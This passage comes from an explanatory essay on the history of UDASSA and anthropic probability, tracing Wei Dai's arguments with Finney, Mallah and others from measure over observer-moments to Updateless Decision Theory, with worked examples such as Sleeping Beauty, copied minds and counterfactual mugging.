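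Dai's answer, as Finney summarised it on 30 January, was to count the information needed to locate a mind as well as to create it. Suppose an encoded observer-moment is a billion bits long. A counting program may take only 20 bits, but specifying which of its outputs is the observer-moment takes about a billion more. Similarly, choosing the right collisions in the vat would take something like a full simulation of the brain. The counting program and the vat therefore contribute almost nothing to the measure of the experience.

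Finney found it odd that noise around a mind should reduce the mind's weight, since a string is the same whatever surrounds it. But he thought that anyone who already favours short programs could hardly object to favouring minds that are easy to find. He was less sure that there was only one way to do this, because penalties for program length, running time and the amount of output all seemed plausible.

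When Finney named the theory UD + ASSA in July 2005, he said he expected the programs that matter most to have two parts. The first part generates a universe in which observers evolve, and the second selects one observer or observer-moment as the output. If the first part has w bits and the second has l bits, the program contributes 2^-(w+l) to the measure of that output.

Consider two people in the same universe, whose program has 400 bits. One of them can be found with a 100-bit locator and the other needs 103 bits. Their moments then get

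2^-(400+100) = 2^-500 and 2^-(400+103) = 2^-503

so the first has 2^3, or 8, times the measure of the second. Both are vastly more probable than they would be if a program had to spell out a billion bits directly.

Finney only "strongly suspect[ed]" that such two-part programs dominate. Describing physics and then a location plausibly takes fewer bits than describing a whole experience, but an even shorter program might use the same bits to describe both the physics and the location, or might not contain anything we would recognise as a universe. In that case the calculation with locators would give the wrong weights, even though the prior would still be well defined.

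Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, arrived at the same theory independently in April 2011, in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*. He proposed applying a simplicity prior directly to experiences. The usual approach picks a universe by simplicity and then needs another rule for the observers in it. Dai commented that this theory had been his main approach to anthropic reasoning until he gave it up for UDT, his later decision theory. Christiano then added a note, quoted by Issa Rice on the wiki page *UDASSA*, crediting Dai and regretting that the arguments were not better known.

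### Copies, simulations and infinite universes

UDASSA gives definite answers, at least in principle, to several questions that had troubled the list's members. It can handle infinitely many observers because their weights shrink as their locators get longer, which keeps the total finite. On Dai's question about copies, two exact copies with 100-bit locators contribute 2^-500 each, which doubles the measure of the experience, and eight such copies have the same effect as making one locator 3 bits shorter.

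Simulated minds count too, if a short program can find them. Rice discusses a case that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits to his former student Andy Drucker. A computer simulates your brain in encrypted form, and the only key is in another galaxy. To read out the experience, a program has to locate both the computer and the key. If locating each takes 100 bits, the experience has a weight of 2^-200 relative to its universe, compared with 2^-100 for an unencrypted simulation. Destroying the key later makes little difference, because the program can look for it at an earlier time.

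*Problems with the Universal Distribution* (Finney 2005) also lists predictions. The laws of physics should have a short program, and the universe should not be much bigger than human existence requires. There should not be vastly more aliens than humans, or vastly more people in the future than are alive now. We should be surprised to find that we are miniaturised or greatly speeded-up minds, unless such minds are very numerous, and we will almost never find that we are million-year-old cavemen.

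Only the first of these has much support, and physicists already believed it. Our universe looks far larger than human life requires, which counts against the second unless smaller universes need longer programs. Dai had doubted that the theory could predict anything, arguing in January 1999 that the assumption that you are a random selection cannot support new conclusions, since you already know who you are. He thought the assumption could only explain, just as the odds of a deal help explain the hand you are holding.

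### Which computer, and which location?

All these weights depend on the choice of a universal computer. In *Computability of consciousness*, a 1999 discussion, Finney thought that averaging over a multiverse would help, because a badly chosen machine would give wrong answers only in a vanishingly small set of worlds. By 2005 he was more worried. Two universal priors agree up to a constant factor, but one machine might make heads more likely on a coin toss while another favours tails, and Finney wrote that "they can't both be right". He hoped that one machine would eventually turn out to be the obvious standard, but admitted that this sounded unlikely.

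The 8-to-1 example shows another problem. The two people may have equally vivid experiences, yet one gets more weight only because a program needs fewer bits to find that person. Rice points out that someone's measure would even change as they moved closer to or further from whatever landmark the shortest program uses. A program could save bits by finding a person once and then following them from moment to moment, which might even out the weights within one life, but the difference between two people would remain. Dai had warned in 1999 that nobody can directly experience their own measure, so our not feeling such changes is not evidence against them. It is still hard to see why a person's distance from a landmark should affect who they expect to be.

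Also, no one knows the locator lengths well enough to use them even in a simple case. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, an experimenter wakes Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she cannot remember earlier wakings. If all three wakings take the same number of bits to specify, heads has a probability of 1/3. But if one bit specifies the coin's result and only the tails wakings need a second bit to tell them apart, the heads waking has a weight of 1/2 and each tails waking has a weight of 1/4, so heads has a probability of 1/2. Rice could not decide which is correct.

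The many-worlds interpretation makes locators even longer. If a history contains 1,000 two-way splits, picking out one branch takes 1,000 bits, and the real number of splits is far greater. Finney, who credited this objection to Dai, feared that a many-worlds universe could contribute essentially nothing to anyone's measure. He considered giving up many-worlds for a universe with a pseudorandom generator, in which a small seed, set before the Big Bang, would determine everything about our lives.

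Dai's argument against the Speed Prior weakens this conclusion. Each branch has a weight of only 2^-1000, but there are 2^1000 of them, so branching doesn't reduce their total weight. A random draw depends on the total weight of observers in such universes, which can be large even if every single branch is improbable. A program that spells out one particular moment might still outweigh all the branches that contain it, depending on how many there are. On a related question, Christiano hoped, in reply to Dai's comment on *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, that the number of ways to specify an observer-moment would explain the Born probabilities, the standard quantum rule for how likely each outcome is.

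*UDASSA*, a short reference entry by King and Ravid last updated in 2023, defends the theory with a version of the dominance theorem. If another sampling rule takes 50 bits to describe, UDASSA gives your observations at least about 2^-50 times the probability that rule gives them. This limits how much worse UDASSA can do than a computable rival, but it does not make the two agree about who you are likely to be, just as the original theorem did not make the universal prior close to Mazer's measure.

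### Worlds that no computer can generate

Dai's most serious objection was that the prior rules out too much. No ordinary program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagined aliens selling black boxes that do this and offering Earth a free sample. The sample passes every test scientists can devise, but an AI programmed with UDASSA forbids the purchase because it assigns such boxes zero probability and attributes the correct answers to chance.

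Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, forwarded a reply from his colleague Moshe Looks, who suggested that the AI could believe in a box that works for programs up to some enormous size S. Dai answered that the AI would give this a probability of only about 2^-S. Solving the halting problem up to size S is equivalent to knowing the first S bits of a number called Chaitin's Omega, and no program much shorter than S bits can produce them. Even after the box had worked for programs up to size S, the AI would treat the next hundred bits as coin tosses and put the chance of the box working up to size S + 100 at 2^-100, whereas a person would be far more willing to trust it.

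Goertzel thought that a finite mind could never have evidence that distinguishes an uncomputable process from one that only exceeds the mind's resources. This seems right about whether the box is uncomputable, but Dai's example with 100 extra bits involves only finite tests, and the AI still predicts their results badly. Finney at first defended the prior. He wrote that believing in it means believing that the aliens are cheating, and that evidence for or against it should come mainly from mathematics and logic. A day later he included the boxes among the challenges to his theory. Finney had also noticed that the prior is itself uncomputable, so if it governs what we experience, we are already in contact with the kind of infinity that he had just called impossible.

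Using a more powerful computer does not solve the problem, because the prior based on any type of machine gives zero probability to some stronger machine. Dai had therefore proposed measuring complexity by the length of an object's description in set theory. If the language has n symbols, a description of length l contributes n^-l to the object's measure. This gives nonzero probability to the halting boxes, but zero to a device that can decide the truth of every statement in set theory. Dai considered such a device very unlikely but not impossible. Finney asked whether the new measure was well defined.

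Dai brought these objections together in *against UD+ASSA, part 2* in September 2007. He wrote that nobody knew what a justification for one particular universal machine would look like, and that set theory raises the same problem because there are many formal set theories. He also argued that our decisions should allow for uncomputable structures unless we are certain they do not exist. By then he no longer thought that decisions require an objective measure, but he worried that someone would program UDASSA into an AI, which would then be unable to believe in uncomputable phenomena whatever it observed.

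Marchal found this worry mysterious, because even a simple formal system for arithmetic can prove that uncomputable things exist. But his reply doesn't address the worry, since a machine can prove theorems about uncomputable functions and still assign zero probability to a box on the table that computes one.

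## Dai's case for decisions in place of anthropic probabilities

Finney and Mallah wanted a measure so they could work out which observer-moments were likely to be theirs. In February 2001, Dai suggested that people could make good decisions without knowing this.

### An oracle without a reference class

Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, started from the difficulty of choosing a reference class. He imagined an oracle that is not conscious and so falls outside most of the classes people had proposed. Its builders gave it a goal, such as maximising some definition of social welfare, which it pursues by answering questions. Given a question, the oracle simulates all possible worlds and finds every instance of itself that has significant measure and is about to answer the same question. For each possible answer, it estimates what would happen across all the worlds if every instance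 gave that answer. It then gives the answer with the best results.

Dai thought that conscious beings could do the same. Someone offered a bet on a tossed coin knows that it landed heads in some worlds and tails in others, and that their instances in these worlds cannot tell which kind they are in. They only have to compare what happens if all these instances accept the bet with what happens if they all refuse.

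Suppose that Bostrom's black-bearded man, once he has seen his beard, can take a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. If his reference class contains all observer-moments, he gives heads a probability of 1/3 and expects to lose about $1.67. If it contains only moments with exactly his information, he gives heads 1/2 and expects to gain $2.50. Dai's method doesn't require him to choose a reference class. Exactly one black-bearded man exists on either outcome, so accepting wins $15 in the heads worlds and loses $10 in the tails worlds. Anyone who gives the two kinds of world equal weight should accept.

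But Dai's method does not supply the weights. Mallah replied that one still needs to know whether "I saw heads" or "I saw tails" thoughts have more measure, and that each type's share of the measure is its effective probability. Dai's oracle already used measure to select which instances to consider.

Mallah agreed that deciding differs from finding something out. For example, he had reasoned in *effective probability* (Mallah 1999) that if most intelligent species in the galaxy have either two legs or four, the two-legged ones are probably the larger group, since we belong to it. No decision depends on this conclusion. He accepted that a reference class for such inferences might leave out some thoughts that a utility function should include, but he thought that any sane person mainly cares about conscious thoughts, and so must identify and measure them before deciding anything.

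Dai answered that people can care about any property of the whole structure of computation. For instance, they might care less about minds in an emulated world than about minds in their own. He considered a goal unreasonable only if it was ill-defined, self-defeating or contradictory. He also argued that anthropic reasoning can't be separated from a decision theory, because nothing constrains a belief that never affects what anyone does. This assumes that one way of reasoning can be better than another only because of its effect on actions. But someone curious about two-legged species can be right or wrong about them without ever acting on the belief.

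On 28 February, Dai described a case in which weighing by measure seems to hurt everyone who does it. Alice and Bob have temporary amnesia and are in identical virtual environments. Button 1 costs whoever presses it $9. Button 2 wins $10 for Alice but costs Bob $10. If each is equally likely to be Alice or Bob, button 2 is worth $0 on average and both press it. Now suppose Bob's mind runs on hardware that gives it 99 times as much measure as Alice's. Button 2 is then worth

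0.01 × 10 - 0.99 × 10 = -$9.80

and both press button 1. In a second round, with the payoffs and the hardware swapped, they press button 1 again. Each has now lost $18, whereas pressing button 2 twice would have cost them nothing overall.

Mallah called this game theory, not a paradox. Two selfish people with good memories and equal measure can also end up worse off if each avoids a larger loss that would have helped the other. He added that players who expected the swap, and who cared equally about Alice's and Bob's money, would press button 2. They would weigh outcomes by how much measure Alice and Bob will have at the end. This is a good answer, but its weights belong to the people who live with the result, not to the moment of decision. Dai later based an argument against the ASSA on that distinction.

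### Is measure a fact or a preference?

On 20 December, Dai (2001), in *relevance of the real measure*, asked why the weights should matter at all. Suppose only two universes are possible, A with measure 0.9 and B with measure 0.1. Their histories are identical until an experiment gives the result "a" in A and "b" in B. Beforehand, someone offers you an even bet of $10 on "a". Weighing by measure, the bet is worth

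0.9 × 10 - 0.1 × 10 = $8

so the standard answer is to accept. But someone who cares only about universe B counts it as a loss of $10, and Dai saw nothing irrational in that. He thought they could refuse even if B had a measure of 0, since B would still exist as a mathematical possibility. In that case, he wondered, why were he and Schmidhuber arguing about whether the real measure was the Speed Prior?

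Dai pointed out that the word "most" already assumes a way of weighing people in different universes, which is a problem for the reply that most people act as if measure matters. He was right, but the same point undermines his own remark in February that evolution decides which goals are more popular within the structure of computation.

Finney replied that measure is more than a label on a universe. In his version of the theory, if a physical system matches your mental state, your chance of experiencing what happens to it is proportional to its measure. Without this link, measure would explain nothing. He compared Dai's example to a single universe in which A has a 90% chance of happening. Someone who cares only about what happens if B occurs could bet on B. This would be rational "in a certain sense" but would turn out badly in practice.

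Dai objected that decisions should aim at effects on the world rather than at one's own experiences. Otherwise everyone would endlessly re-run simulations of their favourite experiences. People also write wills, although they will never see the effects. These examples show that people can care about things they will not experience, but not that they may weigh universes in any proportions they like, which Dai needed to show.

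He then brought in evolution. In a single universe, people who bet on unlikely outcomes would die out, but in the multiverse, someone who cares only about B does very well in B, where Finney does badly. Finney accepted this symmetry but said each of us is more likely to encounter high-measure worlds "because that is what measure means". This assumes the point in dispute, since defining measure that way doesn't show that any weights with that property exist.

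Finney also imagined running two simulated worlds with conscious inhabitants. Labelling one "0.9" and the other "0.1" would change nothing for the inhabitants, but running the first world nine times as often might plausibly make them more likely to experience it. Finney did not find this very helpful, because it rests on assumptions as arbitrary as simply requiring measure to behave like probability. Dai replied that the inhabitants would not notice the extra runs either, and that it was unclear why they should care nine times as much about that world. He was right that they would not notice, but this does not show which world they are likely to be in, because, as Dai himself had argued in 1999, nobody can directly experience their own measure.

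Dai proposed instead that all possible universes exist and that there is no objective measure. On this view, each person weights the universes by how much they care about each one, and these weights are part of their utility function. A theory of everything is then a guide to how people should act, given their weights. Someone who adopts the Speed Prior, for example, should act as if large-scale quantum computation is impossible.

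Betting behaviour cannot settle whether Dai or Finney is right. A person who gives A and B weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and values a dollar equally in both, accepts the same bets as someone who weighs them equally but values a dollar in A nine times as much. But Dai's view gives up an explanation that Finney wanted measure to provide. If I care little about worlds with flying rabbits, I have no reason to prepare for one, but that does not explain why I have never seen one. Dai answered that without a decision theory, a prediction is only a number attached to a statement. This addresses what predictions are for, but does not explain the absence of flying rabbits.

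George Levy, who remarked that Dai had been asking for a decision theory "for a long time", thought the answer depends on the observer. If your utility is your own probability of existing, every decision is conditional on your survival. If you then arrange to survive only in branches where you win the lottery, you are certain to win given that you survive, so there is no point in working overtime. Your family will probably be worse off, so from their point of view you should work overtime and buy life insurance. This supports Dai's claim that people with different utility functions can draw opposite conclusions from the same physics. But Levy concluded that overtime is pointless by choosing a utility function that ignores every branch where the person dies, so his example is not evidence that measure is subjective.

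### Copies that decide together

In June 2002 Dai went further and argued that self-sampling rules out reasonable preferences. Dai (2002), *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, described an experiment in which a person called A1 is about to become four people: A1, A2, B1 and B2. The experimenter shows A1 and A2 the millionth binary digit of pi, and shows B1 and B2 the opposite digit. Nobody knows which copy he is, and each has to guess the true digit. For a correct guess, A1, B1 and B2 get a very pleasant experience, E1, while A2 gets a slightly less pleasant one, E2. Copies who guess wrong get nothing and stop running at once.

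If all four guess the digit they see, A1 and A2 are right, and the results are one E1 and one E2. If all four guess the opposite digit, B1 and B2 are right, and the result is E1 twice. Let E1 be worth 10 and E2 be worth 8. A copy who gives himself a 1/4 chance of being each of the four gets

guess the digit shown: 1/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 8 = 4.5

guess the opposite digit: 1/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 10 = 5

The second strategy wins whenever E1 is better than E2. But someone might value variety and prefer one of each. Dai therefore suggested that a person consider himself all four copies at once and compare the pairs of results directly.

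Standish could not see how the value of a pair of experiences could be anything other than a probability-weighted sum. Dai then replaced the experiences with prizes that the copies win for the original person, who prefers a television to a stereo but would rather have one of each than two televisions. Three days later, Finney argued that the values of experiences must add if the experiences cannot affect each other. A twentieth apple is worth little to someone who has already eaten 19, but in 20 separate universes each apple is as good as the first. Neither objection works against the version with prizes, because one person receives both prizes.

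Yet on 27 June Dai withdrew his claim. As Dai (2002), in *SSA and game theory*, explained in July, he had forgotten that the copies' decisions interact. In a simpler version, copies A and B each choose option 1 or 2 without knowing which copy they are. Option 1 wins a good television if A chooses it and a stereo if B does. Option 2 wins a worse television if A chooses it and a good one if B does. Suppose a good television with a stereo is worth 10, a worse television with a stereo is worth 8, and two good televisions are worth 7. If you expect the other copy to choose option 1, choosing it too is worth 10, while choosing option 2 is worth

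0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 7 = 7.5

Both copies choosing option 1 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by switching alone, so self-sampling is compatible with a preference for variety after all.

Dai now also rejected the idea of being all the copies at once, because of a game he called the Amnesiac Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners each get one year if both cooperate and five years if both defect. If only one defects, he gets three months and the other gets ten years. Neither remembers which prisoner he is. Someone who considers himself both prisoners will cooperate. But a prisoner who wants a short sentence for himself and expects the other to cooperate does better by defecting, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium.

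Finney answered that if both prisoners run the same deterministic program, they must make the same choice. Each has "no more freedom to behave differently than does an image in a mirror", so only two of the four outcomes are possible, and mutual cooperation is the better one.

He applied this to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a large prize in a box only if it predicts that you will take that box and leave a smaller prize behind. Suppose it predicts your choice by running your program, then rewinds the program and runs it again for the real choice. You cannot tell which run you are in, so there is a 50% chance that your decision causes the box to be full or empty.

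This does not help two strangers who have only forgotten who they are, since they might still choose differently. For exact copies, though, Finney was defending Dai's February 2001 proposal, in which the oracle considered only what would happen if all its instances gave the same answer.

Dai described decisions in that way again in *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure* (Dai 2006), where he asked how a mathematical structure should ideally make a decision. It should identify the structure that corresponds to its present observer-moment, find the larger structures that contain it, and decide which of them it cares about. Then it should work out each option's consequences in those structures and choose the option whose consequences it prefers overall. Whether a structure exists physically makes no difference. Marchal objected that nobody can identify the structure that corresponds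 to their own first-person experience.

### The die game and the path to UDT

In September 2007 Dai explained why he had left UDASSA, using a thought experiment (Dai 2007, *against UD+ASSA, part 1*). A mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer and will support your family if you win a game. The scientist rolls a fair ten-sided die, and you guess whether it shows 0. If it does, he makes 90 more copies of you before you answer. All the copies run identically and give the same answer.

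Of the 100 copies across the ten possible results, 91 are in the universe where the die shows 0, so the ASSA gives 0 a probability of 0.91. But guessing "0" helps your family in only one universe, while guessing "not 0" helps them in nine, so Dai would guess "not 0". He argued that decisions should depend on the measure of the outcomes he cares about, not on his own measure. The two measures have always been proportional because nobody can copy minds yet, and he thought this was why the ASSA seems right.

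Papaioannou pointed out that the scientist copies the player but not the family. The problem would change if the scientist copied both, or if the player wanted a reward for himself. Marchal called this an important point. It explains why the two measures differ, but it is not an objection to Dai's method. If the scientist copied the families too, Dai could count 91 supported families for "0" and nine for "not 0", and would change his guess.

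Finney's reply was harder to answer. He argued that if the 91 copies had lived separate lives for several days, you would find it compelling to think you were in the larger group, yet you should still guess "not 0". Ignoring a probability when choosing therefore does not show that it is wrong. Dai asked why anyone should bother with a probability they end up ignoring.

One can keep the 0.91 and still reach Dai's answer. The 91 copies together win support for one family, so each is responsible for 1/91 of it. Guessing "0" is then worth 0.91 × 1/91 = 0.01 and guessing "not 0" is worth 0.09, which is Dai's ratio of one to nine. When Dai reposted the argument in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, one reader noted that the payment comes once per universe, not once per copy. Another questioned the 0.91. Under the universal prior, specifying one of 90 copies takes about 6.5 extra bits, so the copies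 might share the original's weight, which would leave the probability of 0 at 0.1. The game shows that the ASSA's probability is not enough to determine a decision, but not that the probability is false.

Dai concluded in part 2 that nobody needs an objective measure if there is no random draw to make. The weights can express how much a person cares about each outcome, as he had proposed in December 2001. Dai wrote in his repost that he moved away from UDASSA before he arrived at UDT. Both posts against UDASSA came almost two years before *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009), which introduced UDT, although his 2011 comment to Christiano reads as if he had replaced UDASSA directly with UDT.

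That post describes an agent with program S and input X, where X contains all the agent's memories and sensory data. The agent examines the programs that might describe the world, finds every place where they run S on X, and chooses the output whose consequences it prefers. This agent is very similar to the oracle of 2001. As in December 2001, the weights on different worlds can be part of the agent's preferences. The agent may also have preferences about combinations of events in different worlds, which can include the preference for variety that Dai had defended in 2002.

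Other parts of UDT do not appear in the 2001 posts. The 2009 agent also considers programs that do not contain S but always produce the same output, and it needs a way to handle uncertainty about mathematics. It does not update its weights on what it sees, either. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Someone who sees heads and dismisses the tails world will refuse. The agent in Dai's example pays if the predictor is reliable enough. With a perfect predictor, being someone who pays is worth

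0.5 × 10,000 - 0.5 × 100 = $4,950

The 2001 posts therefore anticipate how UDT treats copies and weights, but they do not contain the whole theory.

Dai's route between them was indirect. In a comment on *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012), he recalled an earlier idea in which the quantum wavefunction never changes and a decision selects the branch in which one's consciousness continues. The list includes Sleeping Beauty and the question of how to make decisions if all possible worlds exist. Under UDT, Beauty can bet without settling whether the probability of heads is 1/2 or 1/3. If she makes an even $1 bet on tails at every waking, she wins $2 on tails and loses $1 on heads, for an average gain of 50 cents. If only one bet counts, her average gain is zero.

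In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai wrote that anthropic reasoning first led him to think in this direction, but he was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. UDT treats different approaches to anthropic reasoning as different preferences, and he asked whether that is correct and where such preferences would come from. UDT also assumes that an agent's preferences do not depend on which person it is. Human preferences seem to depend on this, as when the amnesiac prisoner wants the short sentence for himself.
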